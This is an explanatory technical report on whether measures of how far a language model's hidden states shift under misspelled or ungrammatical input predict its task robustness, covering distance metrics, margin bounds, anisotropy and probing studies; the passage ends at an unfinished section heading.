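# Does a language model's internal sensitivity to noisy or ungrammatical text predict how well it copes with such text?

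## The question and the measurements it compares

A language model is a neural network that assigns a probability to every possible next piece of a text. Much of what people type into these models contains misspellings, dropped words or wrong verb forms, and a model that does well on clean benchmark questions often does worse when the same questions contain errors. The errors also change the numbers the network computes on the way to its answer. Researchers with access to those numbers can measure the change without scoring any answers, so it would be a convenient warning sign if it tracked performance on real tasks. Whether it does depends a good deal on which change they measure and what they want to predict.

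### One question in three versions

TREC, a set of short questions that researchers use to test text classifiers, includes "What does a barometer measure?" A misspelled version is "What does a baromter measure?" *Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Language Models to Input Perturbations* (Moradi and Samwald, 2021) gives an ungrammatical version, "What do a barometer measure?" A human reader would give the same answer to all three.

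Before the network processes text, a tokenizer cuts it into tokens, which are words or word fragments from a fixed vocabulary. A misspelled word is usually missing from that vocabulary, so the tokenizer splits it into fragments. For example, "baromter" might become "bar", "om" and "ter". This change in how a word splits is called retokenization. Writing "do" instead of "does" does not cause retokenization, because one ordinary token replaces another.

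The model turns each token into a vector, often several thousand numbers long, and passes the vectors through a stack of layers (32 in the small model Phi-3.5, 48 in Qwen2.5-14B). Each layer updates every token's vector with information from other tokens. The vector for one token at one layer is called a hidden state. In decoder-only models, the type behind most chatbots, information flows only from earlier tokens to later ones. The clean and misspelled questions therefore have the same hidden states for "What does a" and start to differ at "baromter". The ungrammatical question starts to differ from the clean one at "do". After the last layer, the model converts the final token's hidden state into a probability for each token in the vocabulary and uses these probabilities to produce the answer.

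The difference between a model's hidden states for clean and altered text does not simply grow or shrink from layer to layer. *Word Recovery in Large Language Models Enables Character-Level Tokenization Robustness* (2026) fed models correctly spelled text one character at a time and checked whether the hidden states came to encode the original whole-word tokens. They largely did, with recovery scores from 51.1 to 96.8 across models and datasets. *TokDrift* (2025) changed names and spacing in program code. At the changed spot, the hidden states had almost no similarity to the originals at the input layer, but they became more similar in later layers. Measurements at layer 1 and layer 20 can therefore give opposite impressions of the same typo.

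### Which errors count

Spelling noise changes the letters of a word. Grammatical noise breaks the rules that connect words, as in "What do a barometer measure?" Orthographic noise changes only letter case or spacing. The error categories of ERRANT, a standard tool for labelling corrections, make the same distinction, and *Organic Data-Driven Approach for Turkish Grammatical Error Correction and LLMs* (2024) reprints them. *Revisiting Classification Taxonomy for Grammatical Errors* (2025) includes a coarser scheme that groups spelling, contractions and capitalization as errors within a single word, separate from errors between words, such as agreement.

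The line between spelling errors and grammatical errors is not sharp. Bryant, Qorib and colleagues (2022), in *Grammatical Error Correction*, note that "accomodation" has nothing to do with grammar, "he would eated" clearly does, and "he eated" is somewhere in between. Typing "their" for "there" is a spelling error that produces a real word. *perturber* (2026), a catalogue of text alterations, treats such errors separately because a model may take the wrong word to be the intended one. Sperduti and Moreo (2025), in *Misspellings in Natural Language Processing*, report that neither linguists nor computer scientists have an agreed definition of a misspelling.

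The source of the errors matters as much as their type. Natural errors are ones that people made. Synthetic errors come from a program, which might swap two neighbouring letters ("nice" to "ncie"), scramble the inside of a word ("absolute" to "alusobte") or replace a letter ("nice" to "nite"). Sperduti and Moreo add a hybrid class, in which a program inserts real misspellings from lists into clean sentences. Synthetic noise is attractive because the clean version already exists. For a natural error, somebody has to write the clean version, and there may be several possible corrections. Bryant and colleagues give the example "I like kiss you", which could become "kissing you" or "to kiss you". Any distance from the clean input then depends on which correction the annotator chose.

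In this report, noisy input means text whose intended meaning a reader can still recover. Some experiments corrupt text much more heavily than that. In *When Is Noise Response Universal?*, Tao, Friedland and Kong (2026) replace up to half of all characters at random, and other experiments shuffle tokens or swap in random ones. Their results may not apply to ordinary typos.

### How far the hidden states move

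"Internal sensitivity" can mean either representation distance or error detectability. Representation distance is how far the hidden states for noisy input lie from those for clean input. Error detectability is how accurately a classifier can use the hidden states to identify words or sentences that contain errors.

At the token level, the usual distance is one minus the cosine of the angle between two hidden states. If a token has hidden state $h_\ell$ at layer $\ell$ on the clean input and $h'_\ell$ on the noisy one, then

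$$d_\ell = 1 - \frac{h_\ell \cdot h'_\ell}{\lVert h_\ell \rVert \, \lVert h'_\ell \rVert}$$

The distance is 0 when the two vectors point the same way and 1 when they are at right angles. For example, (3, 4) and (4, 3) have a dot product of 24 and each has length 5, so their cosine is 0.96 and their distance is 0.04. The vectors' lengths don't affect the distance, so (3, 4) and (6, 8) are at distance 0. *Stochasticity in Tokenisation Improves Robustness* (2026) instead uses the straight-line distance between the two vectors after scaling both to length one. That equals $\sqrt{2d_\ell}$, or 0.28 in the first example, and it ranks any set of pairs in the same order.

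A misspelled word may be split into three tokens where the clean word has one, which complicates this comparison. A common solution is to compare the model's representations at the last token of each word, which can include information from the rest of the word.

At the sentence level one vector has to stand for the whole input. Labiosa, Buff and colleagues (2026), in *Sensitivity, Causality, and Repair Dissociate*, average the hidden states of all tokens at a layer, giving $\bar{h}_\ell$ for the clean input and $\bar{h}'_\ell$ for the noisy one, and compute what they call layer-wise representation divergence:

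$$\mathrm{LRD}(\ell) = 1 - \cos(\bar{h}_\ell, \bar{h}'_\ell)$$

Averaging hidden states across tokens removes the problem of unequal token counts, but it also dilutes local changes. If one token in ten moves and the other nine don't, the average moves only a tenth as far as that token. The alternative is to use the last token of the whole input. *Quantifying and Mitigating Korean Jamo-Level Typographical Vulnerabilities in Large Language Models* (2026) does this, and scores each layer by the squared distance between the mean clean and the mean misspelled hidden state, divided by the spread within the two groups. A layer scores high when typos push many inputs in a consistent direction.

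Centered kernel alignment (CKA) compares whole sets of hidden states. Let $X$ hold the clean hidden states at one layer, one row per token, and $Y$ the noisy ones, after subtracting the mean from each column. Then

$$\mathrm{CKA}(X, Y) = \frac{\lVert X^\top Y \rVert_F^2}{\lVert X^\top X \rVert_F \, \lVert Y^\top Y \rVert_F}$$

where $\lVert \cdot \rVert_F$ is the square root of the sum of all squared entries. *Representation Potentials of Foundation Models for Multimodal Alignment* (2025) has a more intuitive reading. Make a table of how similar each row of $X$ is to every other row, make the same table for $Y$, and CKA is the cosine between the two tables. It runs from 0 to 1, and 1 means that the internal pattern of similarities is identical.

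CKA is a similarity, so a low value means a large change. It misses any shift that all the rows share, because it subtracts the means. If a typo moved every hidden state by the same vector, CKA would stay at exactly 1, while the cosine distance could be large. Retokenization, on the other hand, can lower CKA by misaligning the rows. In *How Perturbations Propagate*, Chan, Liu and colleagues (2026) cut all inputs to 128 tokens because CKA needs tables of equal size, but once a typo has added a token, row 40 of the clean table and row 40 of the noisy one no longer belong to the same word. They warn that their CKA values for typos therefore mix retokenization with changes in the representation itself.

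### Whether an error is detectable

Error detectability requires a probe. Belinkov (2021), in *Probing Classifiers*, describes the idea as training a classifier to predict some linguistic property from a model's representations. The simplest probe for errors takes a hidden state $h$ and outputs

$$p(\text{error}) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(w \cdot h + b)}}$$

Training adjusts $w$ and $b$ on labelled examples and leaves the language model unchanged. For *Probing for targeted syntactic knowledge through grammatical error detection* (2022), researchers took essays by learners of English, corrected every error except those in subject-verb agreement, and kept the sentences that still had an error. This gave them 1,936 sentences for training and 142 for validation.

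Errors that shift a model's representations further aren't always easier for a probe to detect. A probe can detect a tiny shift if it always points the same way, but a simple probe may fail to detect a large shift that points a different way for each error. High probe accuracy also doesn't always reflect the language model, because a big enough probe can learn to spot errors by itself. *On the data requirements of probing* (2022) raises this concern. Even when a small probe succeeds, it shows only that the information is available, not that the model uses it.

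### What happens to the output

Between the hidden states and the final score lies the next-token distribution. To compare the clean distribution $P$ with the noisy distribution $Q$, researchers often use the Jensen–Shannon divergence, which measures each against their average $M$:

$$\mathrm{JS}(P, Q) = \tfrac{1}{2}\sum_i P_i \log\frac{P_i}{M_i} + \tfrac{1}{2}\sum_i Q_i \log\frac{Q_i}{M_i}$$

It is 0 for identical distributions and log 2 (about 0.69) for distributions that do not overlap. Tao and colleagues chose it for their 18 decoder-only models because it is symmetric, has an upper limit and is defined even when the distributions do not overlap.

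*Evaluating and Improving the Robustness of Large Language Models* (2026) computes a robustness score from this divergence, averaged over the steps of a generated answer. The score measures how stable the output is. Users care about robustness in the sense of how little task performance falls when noisy input replaces clean input, which stable output doesn't guarantee. Suppose a model chooses the more probable of two answers. If noise lowers the probability of the right answer from 0.99 to 0.60, the divergence is 0.143 and the model still answers correctly. If noise lowers it from 0.51 to 0.49, the divergence is only 0.0002, but the model now answers incorrectly.

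Task performance under noise can be measured in three ways. Accuracy drop is the accuracy on clean input minus the accuracy on noisy input. Flip rate is the share of all questions that the model answers correctly on clean input but wrongly on noisy input. Survival share is the number of questions the model answers correctly on both inputs, divided by the number it answers correctly on clean input. The table below uses invented data for two models on ten questions and includes a representation distance for model A.

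| Question | Distance in A | A, clean | A, noisy | B, clean | B, noisy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.05 | right | right | right | right |
| 2 | 0.12 | right | right | right | right |
| 3 | 0.20 | right | wrong | right | right |
| 4 | 0.08 | right | right | right | right |
| 5 | 0.31 | right | wrong | right | wrong |
| 6 | 0.10 | right | wrong | right | right |
| 7 | 0.24 | right | right | wrong | right |
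| 8 | 0.18 | right | wrong | right | right |
| 9 | 0.06 | right | right | wrong | wrong |
| 10 | 0.22 | wrong | wrong | wrong | wrong |

Model A's accuracy falls from 90% on clean text to 50% on noisy text, a drop of 40 points. Four of its ten answers flip from right to wrong, a flip rate of 40%, and five of its nine correct answers stay correct, or 56%. Model B scores 70% on both versions, so its accuracy drop is zero. Its answer to question 5 still flips, a flip rate of 10%, but its answer to question 7 happens to change from wrong to right, which cancels the loss. Six of B's seven correct answers stay correct, or 86%, a larger share than A's, although someone choosing by clean score would pick A.

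Papers define flip rate differently. *Evaluating LLM Robustness Under Domain-Specific Prompt Perturbations in Public Health Applications* (Zhao and Yang, 2026) counts every changed answer, including a change from one wrong answer to another. By that count, B has at least two flips. The paper tested false health claims and lay wording instead of typos, but its results show how much flip rate can differ from the drop in accuracy. When the prompt contained a false claim, Qwen2.5-7B and GPT-4.1-Nano both changed about 19.5% of their answers, while accuracy fell by 6 points for one and 8 for the other.

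Real models behave like the invented pair. Ganesh, Dozier and Seals (2026), in *Selecting Open-Weight Language Models for Zero-Shot Intent Classification*, tested how well 41 models identified what the user wanted in 500 requests to a voice assistant. Qwen2-7B-Instruct had the best clean accuracy, 71.8%, but lost 11.7 points to typos. Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct started at 62.4% and lost 1.3 points, so it was about a point ahead on the noisy requests. Ganesh and colleagues generated the typos only once, so the exact gap deserves little weight, but a ninefold difference in the drop is unlikely to be luck. Instruction tuning, the extra training that makes a model follow requests, may contribute to this pattern. *Evaluating Robustness of Large Language Models Against Multilingual Typographical Errors* (2025) tested 18 open models and reports that instruction tuning raised clean scores and may also have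 made models more vulnerable to typos.

The survival share also has a weakness, because each model is scored on a different set of questions. B's share is based on seven questions and A's on nine, so if the two extra questions are hard, the comparison makes B look better than it should.

### Four different predictions

Two common statistics measure how well a measurement predicts failure. Spearman's rank correlation compares two orderings and runs from −1 (exactly reversed) through 0 (unrelated) to 1 (identical). AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, is used when the outcome is either fail or survive. It equals the chance that a randomly chosen failing case has a higher value than a randomly chosen surviving one, and random guessing would give 0.5. In the table, model A has four flips and five survivors, which makes 20 pairs. The flipped question has the larger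 distance in 16 of them, so the AUROC is 0.80. The count excludes question 10 because model A got it wrong to begin with.

The 0.80 applies only to ranking one model's inputs. It is not evidence of whether model A is more robust than model B, whether typos hurt performance more than wrong verb forms, or which layer is responsible. Each of these predictions needs its own evidence, because a measurement can do well on one and badly on another.

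*Which inputs fail.* Labiosa and colleagues measured sentence-level distance on school mathematics problems and compared the problems a model got wrong under noise with those the same model got right. In Phi-3.5, the two groups were indistinguishable up to about layer 14 for most kinds of noise. Near the top of the network, the failing problems had larger distances, by 0.4 to 0.6 standard deviations for most kinds. If the distances in both groups followed bell curves of equal width, the AUROC would be roughly 0.61 to 0.66, which is better than guessing but too low to flag individual questions reliably.

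*Which models are robust.* Now each model counts as one data point, and a study of five models has five, however many questions it asks. The same paper contains a striking reversal. With three further kinds of typo, the final-layer distance was 0.066 to 0.105 in Llama-3-8B and only 0.016 to 0.023 in Phi-3.5. Yet 87 to 90% of Llama's correct answers survived, against 60 to 72% of Phi's. Larger distances went with failure inside a model, and between these two models they went with robustness. (Phi also had the better clean score, 85.4% to 78.4%.)

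Kinds of error can be ranked by how much harm they do, but the ranking depends on how harm is measured. Chan and colleagues corrupted 30% of the text given to GPT-2, far more than ordinary typing errors would. Replacing characters changed the generated text more than replacing whole tokens did, with an edit distance of 0.88 against 0.58 on a scale from 0 to 1. But token replacement did more harm as measured by negative log-likelihood, which reflects how improbable the model finds the text, at 8.57 against 7.21. No internal measurement can match both rankings. Task scores can give yet another result. In Moradi and Samwald's tests, the encoder model BERT's score on TREC questions fell from 90.4 to 77.4 with inserted characters, but only to 88.2 with wrong verb forms like the one in the barometer question.

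Activation patching can test whether the layers where clean and noisy hidden states differ most are the ones that cause a failure. Researchers replace hidden states from the noisy run with those from the clean run, one layer at a time, and check whether the right answer returns. In the two models where Labiosa and colleagues trusted the procedure, restoring the clean hidden states tended to help least at the layers where the noise had moved them furthest. The rank correlation across layers between recovery and the distance from clean to noisy states was −0.88 for Phi-3.5 and −0.72 for Llama-3-8B. Neighbouring layers are so similar that each correlation rests on the equivalent of three to five independent observations.

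## Why a small internal change limits damage and a large one need not cause it

Some mismatches between distance and harm follow from geometry alone, and a hidden state with only two numbers is enough to show why.

### The margin argument

Suppose a model chooses between two answers by computing a single score from its last hidden state $h$:

$$s(h) = w \cdot h + b$$

A positive score gives the first answer and a negative score the second. This weighted sum is called a linear readout, and training fixes $w$ and $b$. If noise moves the hidden state from $h$ to $h + \delta$, the score changes by exactly $w \cdot \delta$. The Cauchy–Schwarz inequality limits that change:

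$$|w \cdot \delta| \le \lVert w \rVert \, \lVert \delta \rVert$$

A flip requires a change at least as large as the margin, $|s(h)|$. The answer is therefore safe whenever

$$\lVert \delta \rVert < \frac{|s(h)|}{\lVert w \rVert}$$

The right-hand side is the shortest distance from $h$ to the boundary where the score is zero. A shift smaller than this distance cannot reach the boundary in any direction, and a larger one reaches it only if the shift goes far enough toward the boundary.

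Let the sign of the first coordinate decide the answer, so $w = (1, 0)$ and $b = 0$.

| Clean state → noisy state | Safe radius | Length of shift | Cosine distance | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (2, 1) → (2, 4) | 2 | 3 | 0.20 | same |
| (2, 1) → (−1, 1) | 2 | 3 | 1.32 | flips |
| (0.2, 3) → (−0.1, 3) | 0.2 | 0.3 | 0.005 | flips |

The first two shifts have the same length but different directions. The third shift's cosine distance is a fortieth of the first's, but it still flips the answer because the clean state was so close to the boundary. The first shift turns the state (2, 1) by 37 degrees, which is less than the 63 degrees to the boundary. The third turns (0.2, 3) by 5.7 degrees, which is enough to cross a boundary only 3.8 degrees away. Dividing the turn by the angle to the boundary gives about 0.6 for the harmless first shift and 1.5 for the harmful third one. This ranks the two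 correctly, whereas raw cosine distance ranks them in the wrong order. Dividing the length of the shift by the safe radius gives 1.5 in all three rows, so that ratio shows only that a flip is possible.

The more dimensions a hidden state has, the more directions it can shift in without harm. In a hidden state of 4,096 numbers, the component along $w$ of a random shift is typically about 1/64 of the shift's length. Shifts inside real models are probably less random. *LLM Layers Immediately Correct Each Other* (2026) found that what a single layer of Llama adds to the hidden state clusters in roughly 500 to 800 of its 4,096 dimensions. If a shift were random within 500 dimensions that include $w$, its component along $w$ would typically be about 1/22 of its length.

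A real model chooses among many thousands of tokens, and each token $i$ has its own readout vector $w_i$. The safe radius for the top token $k$ is then the smallest value, over all rivals $j$, of its lead in score divided by $\lVert w_k - w_j \rVert$. Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Confidence*, define a related radius that limits the change in the whole probability distribution:

$$\delta_{\mathrm{TCB}} = \frac{\epsilon}{\sqrt{\sum_i o_i^2 \lVert w_i - \mu \rVert^2}}$$

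Here $o_i$ is the probability of token $i$ and $\mu$ is the probability-weighted average of the readout vectors. To a first-order approximation, a shift shorter than $\delta_{\mathrm{TCB}}$ changes the vector of probabilities by at most $\epsilon$. On 360 prompts where the model was confident, the radius $\delta_{\mathrm{TCB}}$ had a correlation of 0.62 with the top token's lead in score. On a more varied set of 309 prompts, that correlation was −0.40, and the radius had a correlation of 0.95 with how evenly the model spread its probability. A model that spreads its probability over many tokens can thus have a large radius and a near-tie between its top tokens. The top token is guaranteed to stay on top only if $\epsilon$ is smaller than its lead in probability divided by $\sqrt{2}$.

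### When more layers follow

The margin argument is exact for the vector that enters the readout. Researchers often measure distance at a much earlier layer, though, and the layers after it can shrink or amplify the shift. Extending the guarantee to that earlier layer requires a limit, called a Lipschitz constant, on how much each later layer can stretch a difference between two inputs.

*GeoLAN* (2026) treats each layer as adding an update to the hidden states. If the update can stretch a shift by at most a factor of $\Lambda$, the layer can stretch it by at most $1 + \Lambda$, and these factors multiply across layers. With $\Lambda = 0.2$ in each of 32 layers, the worst case is $1.2^{32}$, or about 340, so the guaranteed safe radius at the first layer is 1/340 of the one at the top. Few typos are likely to cause a shift that small. The result also assumes that every token's hidden state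 stays in the same region of the space, and a misspelling may break that assumption.

In practice, layers rarely amplify a change as much as they could. Labiosa and colleagues found that Phi-3.5 removed 34 to 60% of the initial sentence-level distance by its final layer. In Llama-3-8B, Mistral-7B and Qwen2.5-7B, the reduction was at most 5% for five of six kinds of noise, and the distance tended to grow with depth. A large distance at layer 1 therefore does not imply the same final distance in Phi-3.5 as in the other three models.

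When a model reasons in several steps, the noisy prompt stays in its context and can affect each step. *Bounds of Chain-of-Thought Robustness* (2025) treats each step as multiplying the existing shift by at most $\gamma$ and adding a new shift from the noisy input. If $\gamma$ is 0.5, five steps shrink the original shift to at most 1/32 of its size, but the added shifts accumulate towards $C/(1-\gamma)$, where $C$ measures how strongly one step responds to the input. The paper concludes that more steps lower the bound on the shift, but by this formula they cannot lower it to zero.

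Instead of a worst case over all inputs, Liu and Chu (2026), in *Understanding the Prompt Sensitivity*, use the slope at one particular input. For the log-probability of the right answer $y$, they obtain

$$|\Delta \log p(y)| \lesssim \lVert \nabla_h \log p(y) \rVert \, \lVert \Delta h \rVert$$

The gradient on the right measures how steeply the log-probability changes with the hidden state, and the formula applies at any layer. In a comparison of 12 wordings of the same multiple-choice prompts, Llama3.2-3B's gradient was larger in early layers and smaller in later ones, while the shift in its hidden states grew from near 0 to about 70. The product of the two rose with depth. In a separate test on Qwen1.5-4B, typos moved the hidden states further than changes to spacing, case and punctuation did, and paraphrases moved them least.

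Liu and Chu take this higher upper bound as evidence that typos are more likely to change the output, but it only allows a larger change. The formula is also an approximation that drops every term beyond the first, which they acknowledge may introduce errors. Dropping those terms is reasonable for tiny shifts but doubtful for a shift of length 70. An exact bound would need the steepest gradient anywhere on the line between the two hidden states, which could be far steeper than the gradient at the clean text's hidden state.

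At a middle layer, a small shift in the last token's hidden state guarantees nothing about the output if the hidden states of other tokens have also moved, because later layers still pass information between tokens. For the guarantee to cover a whole written answer, the shift must also stay within the safe radius at every token the model generates, and a worked solution to a mathematics problem may run to hundreds of tokens.

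### What averaging hides

Sentence-level distances often use the average of all hidden states. The margin argument does not apply to that average, because the model does not compute its answer from it. Suppose one of 20 identical unit vectors turns by 50 degrees. The cosine distance at that token is $1 - \cos 50° = 0.357$, but the average of the 20 vectors turns by only 2.2 degrees, a distance of 0.0008. The distance shrinks by a factor of about 470 because, for small angles, it is roughly proportional to the square of the angle. In a prompt of 200 tokens, the same change would move the average by about a hundredth of the distance it does with 20.

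A turn of 50 degrees is realistic. *Latent Undertow* (David, Fomin and LeVi, 2026) reports rotations of 43 to 56 degrees at mistyped tokens in three models, fading to less than 15% of that within about ten tokens. The other 19 tokens in the example are less realistic, because they are identical and do not move. Shifts can also cancel. If one token moves by $\delta$ and another by $-\delta$, the average does not change.

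Length distorts averaged distances even between texts that have nothing to do with each other. Mitra and Kumar (2026), in *Mean-Pooled Cosine Similarity is Not Length-Invariant*, model each token's hidden state as a vector that all tokens share plus an independent random part. Averaging keeps the shared vector and shrinks the random part. For two texts of $m$ and $n$ tokens, the expected cosine is approximately

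$$\frac{1}{\sqrt{(1 + r/m)(1 + r/n)}}$$

where $r$ is the squared length of the random part divided by that of the shared vector. In their simulation with random vectors, $r$ was about 41. That puts two unrelated texts of 10 tokens each at a distance of 0.80, and two of 1,000 tokens each at 0.04. They also tested translations in Mistral-7B, where the ratio of token counts explained 23% of the variation in cosine between English and French sentences and 33% between English and German. A noisy text shares most of its tokens with the clean one, so the formula does not carry over directly, but a comparison of averaged distances between short and long prompts has the same weakness.

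### Why raw distances are hard to compare between models

The shared vector in that formula is a form of anisotropy, the tendency of hidden states to crowd into a few directions. The degree of crowding can vary widely, even within one network. *Lost in State Space* (2026) ran ten sentences on unrelated topics through Mamba, an alternative to the usual transformer design. The average cosine similarity between the sentences was 0.9999 in the network's final internal state but 0.453 when its token outputs were averaged. A cosine distance of 0.01 would be about 100 times the average distance between unrelated sentences in the final state, but about a fiftieth of it in the averaged outputs.

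Often only a few coordinates cause the crowding. Timkey and van Schijndel (2021), in *All Bark and No Bite*, studied four older models and found that one to five "rogue dimensions" dominated cosine similarity in the later layers. In the last layer of XLNet, one coordinate averaged 180, while the other 767 averaged close to zero with a standard deviation of 0.77. If that coordinate never changed and the others were random, the cosine distance between two unrelated tokens would be only about 0.014, so even a typo that scrambled every other coordinate would barely change the cosine similarity. When they set individual dimensions to zero, the ones that dominated cosine similarity did not dominate the model's predictions, though the mismatch was milder in BERT.

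The problem persists in newer models, to varying degrees. In *Latent Performance Profiling of Large Language Models* (2026), the largest dimension held about 9% of the variance on average and ranged from 1 to 17% across models. *Kronecker Embeddings* (2026) examined six models and reports that the token embeddings of GPT-OSS-120B were about 60 times as anisotropic as those of the next highest. Size does not explain the differences. Parupudi's *Anisotropy Decides Cosine vs. Rank Metrics for Text Embeddings* (2026) used 19 models to judge how similar sentences are in meaning. Replacing cosine with the best alternative improved the rank correlation with the reference labels by 0.067 in Qwen2.5-7B but by only 0.004 in SFR-Embedding-Mistral, which also has seven billion parameters. Removing the most crowded directions restored most of what cosine had lost.

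Timkey and van Schijndel recommend standardizing each dimension by subtracting its mean and dividing by its standard deviation. Researchers can also report a typo's distance as a share of the distance between unrelated texts. These methods make the units more comparable, but neither method measures how far the clean state was from the boundary.

CKA subtracts the means, which removes constant offsets, but dimensions with high variance still dominate it, so Chan and colleagues dropped the five highest-variance dimensions before computing it. They also chose not to compare CKA between models, partly because typos misalign the tokens. A single extreme token can bring CKA close to zero. In *Reliability of CKA as a Similarity Measure in Deep Learning*, Davari, Horoi and colleagues (2022) prove that if two sets of hidden states are identical except for one row, and that row moves ever further away,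 CKA approaches a limit of roughly $\sqrt{D}/n$ for a typical row, where $n$ is the number of rows and $D$ is the effective number of dimensions. With 1,000 rows and $D = 25$, the limit is about 0.005, although 999 rows have not changed.

Davari and colleagues also connect CKA to the margin argument. Moving all the hidden states on one side of a boundary a long way parallel to it leaves every score and margin unchanged but can sharply lower CKA.

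CKA can also come out too high. As *The System Prompt Illusion* (2026) points out, it ignores any rotation of the whole set, but a fixed readout would give different answers after such a rotation. CKA is also biased upwards when there are more dimensions than rows, as *Correcting Biased Centered Kernel Alignment Measures in Biological and Artificial Neural Networks* (2024) describes. An input of 128 tokens to the smallest GPT-2 gives 128 rows of 768 numbers. For two unrelated sets of independent random vectors of that shape, the expected CKA is about 768/(768 + 128), or 0.86. Real hidden states crowd together, so their bias should be smaller.

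### Models that differ only by an affine map

Two models can hold the same information in different coordinates. An affine map multiplies a vector by a matrix and adds a constant vector, which covers rotating, stretching and shifting. Chan, Boumasmoud and colleagues (2024), in *On Affine Homotopy between Language Encoders*, ask what follows if such a map turns the output of one encoder, a model that represents each text as a vector, into the output of another. Write $f(x)$ and $g(x)$ for the two vectors for text $x$, and suppose that $f(x) = A\,g(x) + c$. Any linear classifier on $f$ then has an exact equivalent on $g$:

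$$w \cdot f(x) + b = (A^\top w) \cdot g(x) + (w \cdot c + b)$$

The two encoders therefore perform equally well on every task that a linear classifier can solve, as long as each has its own classifier. If the map is only approximate, the classifiers' output probabilities differ by at most a constant times the map's largest error on any text.

In tests on ELECTRA, RoBERTa and 25 versions of BERT that differed only in their random starting point, the misfit of the best affine map between two encoders had a rank correlation of 0.08 to 0.53 with the difference in classifier outputs across four tasks. The linear correlation was higher, at 0.20 to 0.71. The guarantee does not cover fine-tuning of the whole model, and real encoders are only roughly affine versions of each other.

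If the map held exactly for all texts, including misspelled ones, the two encoders with their matching classifiers would give the same answers to every typo and would be equally robust. Their representation distances could still differ. In the two-number example, multiplying the second coordinate by 10 turns the move from (2, 1) to (2, 4) into a move from (2, 10) to (2, 40). The cosine distance falls from 0.20 to 0.011, but the sign of the first coordinate still decides the answer. Ranking models by raw distance can therefore place one above another when both are equally robust.

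In practice, researchers fit the map on a finite set of texts, usually clean ones. A good fit on those texts does not show that the encoders also agree on misspelled text, and with few texts it may be meaningless. *Similarity of Neural Network Representations Revisited* (Kornblith et al., 2019) shows that a similarity measure unaffected by invertible linear maps cannot give meaningful results when the vectors have more dimensions than there are data points.

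The two encoders could instead be a single model reading clean text and the same model reading noisy text. An affine map between them would show that a new classifier trained on the noisy hidden states could do as well as the old one did on clean text. But a deployed model keeps its old readout. If noise replaced every $h$ with $-h$, the existing readout with $b = 0$ would reverse every answer, even though a new classifier would recover them all.

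## Probing studies: what hidden states reveal about errors and what survives them

Some probing studies test how well a probe can detect errors in the text from a model's hidden states. Others train a probe on something a task needs, such as whether a statement is true, and check how much worse it does on noisy text. Neither kind measures representation distance. Most of the evidence compares models or kinds of error, so it does little to predict which individual inputs a model will fail on.

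### Do the encoders that detect errors best also lose least?

In *On the Robustness of Language Encoders against Grammatical Errors*, Yin, Long and colleagues (2020) measured how detectable errors were in ELMo, BERT and RoBERTa, and how much errors hurt the same models' task performance. All three models are encoders, so each task needs an additional component trained to give the answer. They are small and old by current standards, but few later studies have measured both detectability and task performance.

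The errors came from NUCLE, a collection of student essays from the National University of Singapore in which about 6% of the words are wrong. Yin and colleagues chose eight common types of error: articles, prepositions, linking words, noun number, subject-verb agreement, verb form, word choice and word order. For the first three, they counted how often students wrote each word in place of another. For the rest, they used rules, such as swapping "grow" and "grows" or replacing a word with one of ten synonyms from a dictionary.

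They put the errors into clean test sentences in two ways. One program sampled errors at roughly the frequencies found in the essays. Another searched for the errors that would do the most harm. The simplest version of this search ranked the words by how much deleting each one lowered the probability of the right answer. It then worked down the list, making the most damaging replacement at each word, until the model's answer changed or the search had replaced 15% of the words.

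On four tasks, Yin and colleagues measured the share of a model's correct answers that errors flipped, which is one minus the survival share. Sampled errors changed about 13% of the words and flipped 2 to 10% of the answers. Errors found by the search changed fewer words, 7 to 10%, but flipped 20 to 61% of the answers. On a fifth task, finding names in text, sampled errors lowered the score by about 3 points, and errors found by the search lowered it by 16 to 18.

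To measure detectability, Yin and colleagues built a separate set of 10,000 sentences for each error type and inserted the error into half of them. They froze the encoder and trained a probe on each layer. The probe averages a sentence's hidden states using learned weights, then classifies the result as correct or incorrect. They counted an error as located if the wrong word had one of the two largest weights in this average, although the training labels never included the error's position.

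| | ELMo | BERT | RoBERTa |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clean accuracy, paraphrase task | 80.3% | 86.5% | 89.9% |
| Flips from sampled errors | 10.0% | 3.7% | 3.0% |
| Flips from searched errors | 60.8% | 31.3% | 20.5% |
| Same, on sentences all models got right | 46.8% | 22.1% | 14.4% |
| Errors detected, best layers | 84.3% | 87.8% | 90.4% |
| Errors located, best layers | 63.3% | 79.3% | 80.3% |

RoBERTa detects errors best and is hurt least by them, and ELMo comes last on both measures. The rankings would match if detectability predicted robustness, but two unrelated rankings of three encoders would also match one time in six. Clean accuracy puts the encoders in the same order on all five tasks, so it would have predicted the same robustness ranking without any probes. RoBERTa was also trained on ten times as much text as BERT, which Yin and colleagues suspect made it more robust, but which could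 equally have made errors easier to detect. The match is also imperfect, since on film reviews sampled errors flipped 4.6% of ELMo's answers and 4.7% of BERT's.

Yin and colleagues fine-tuned BERT and RoBERTa for the tasks, which changes the weights throughout the network, but they ran the probes on the original versions. The hidden states they scored were therefore not the ones that produced the task answers.

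When types of error are compared, however, the more detectable ones did more damage, if anything. Subject-verb agreement errors were the easiest to detect in both BERT (95.3%) and RoBERTa (95.7%), and they were the second most common type in successful searches. Word-order errors were the hardest to detect (73.8% and 76.0%) and did almost no harm. On the inference task, where the model decides whether one sentence follows from another, the rank correlation between a type's detectability and its number of appearances in successful searches is about 0.5 in both models.

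Those counts are a poor measure of harm, though, because they tend to be higher for errors that can be inserted in many places. Most content words have synonyms, while a word-order error requires an adverb next to an adjective, participle or modal verb. Flips per inserted error would be a fairer measure. Some replacements also obscured the original meaning, such as one that changed the "most active parts" of an animal to its "most alive parts". When two of the researchers judged 200 altered examples, they gave the same answer as before on about 88%, so some of the flips may be reasonable answers to a changed sentence.

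The best layer depends on whether the probe has to detect that a sentence contains an error or locate the error. Detection accuracy was about 65% even with probes on the input vectors, before any context enters, where guessing gives 50%. In BERT, detection was best around layers 7 to 9. But for agreement errors, the probe located 59.6% of errors at layer 9 and 92.4% at layer 10, while detection barely changed (94.4% to 94.9%). A probe can therefore detect errors well at a layer where it often gives its largest weights to words that aren't part of the error.

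Yin and colleagues also tested how an error affects BERT's predictions of the words around it. BERT was originally trained to fill in hidden words, so they took a student's sentence and its correction, hid the same word in both, and compared the probabilities BERT gave it. In "the financial burden of these group of people", the wrong "these" lowered the probability of "group" by 0.41 and that of "burden" by only 0.01. On average, the drops were largest near the error, especially at words grammatically tied to it. An agreement error mostly affected the word before the verb, which is often its subject. This shows that errors change BERT's predictions as well as leaving a trace that a probe can detect, but the test does not show whether larger drops lead to worse task performance.

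### A different probe changes the ranking

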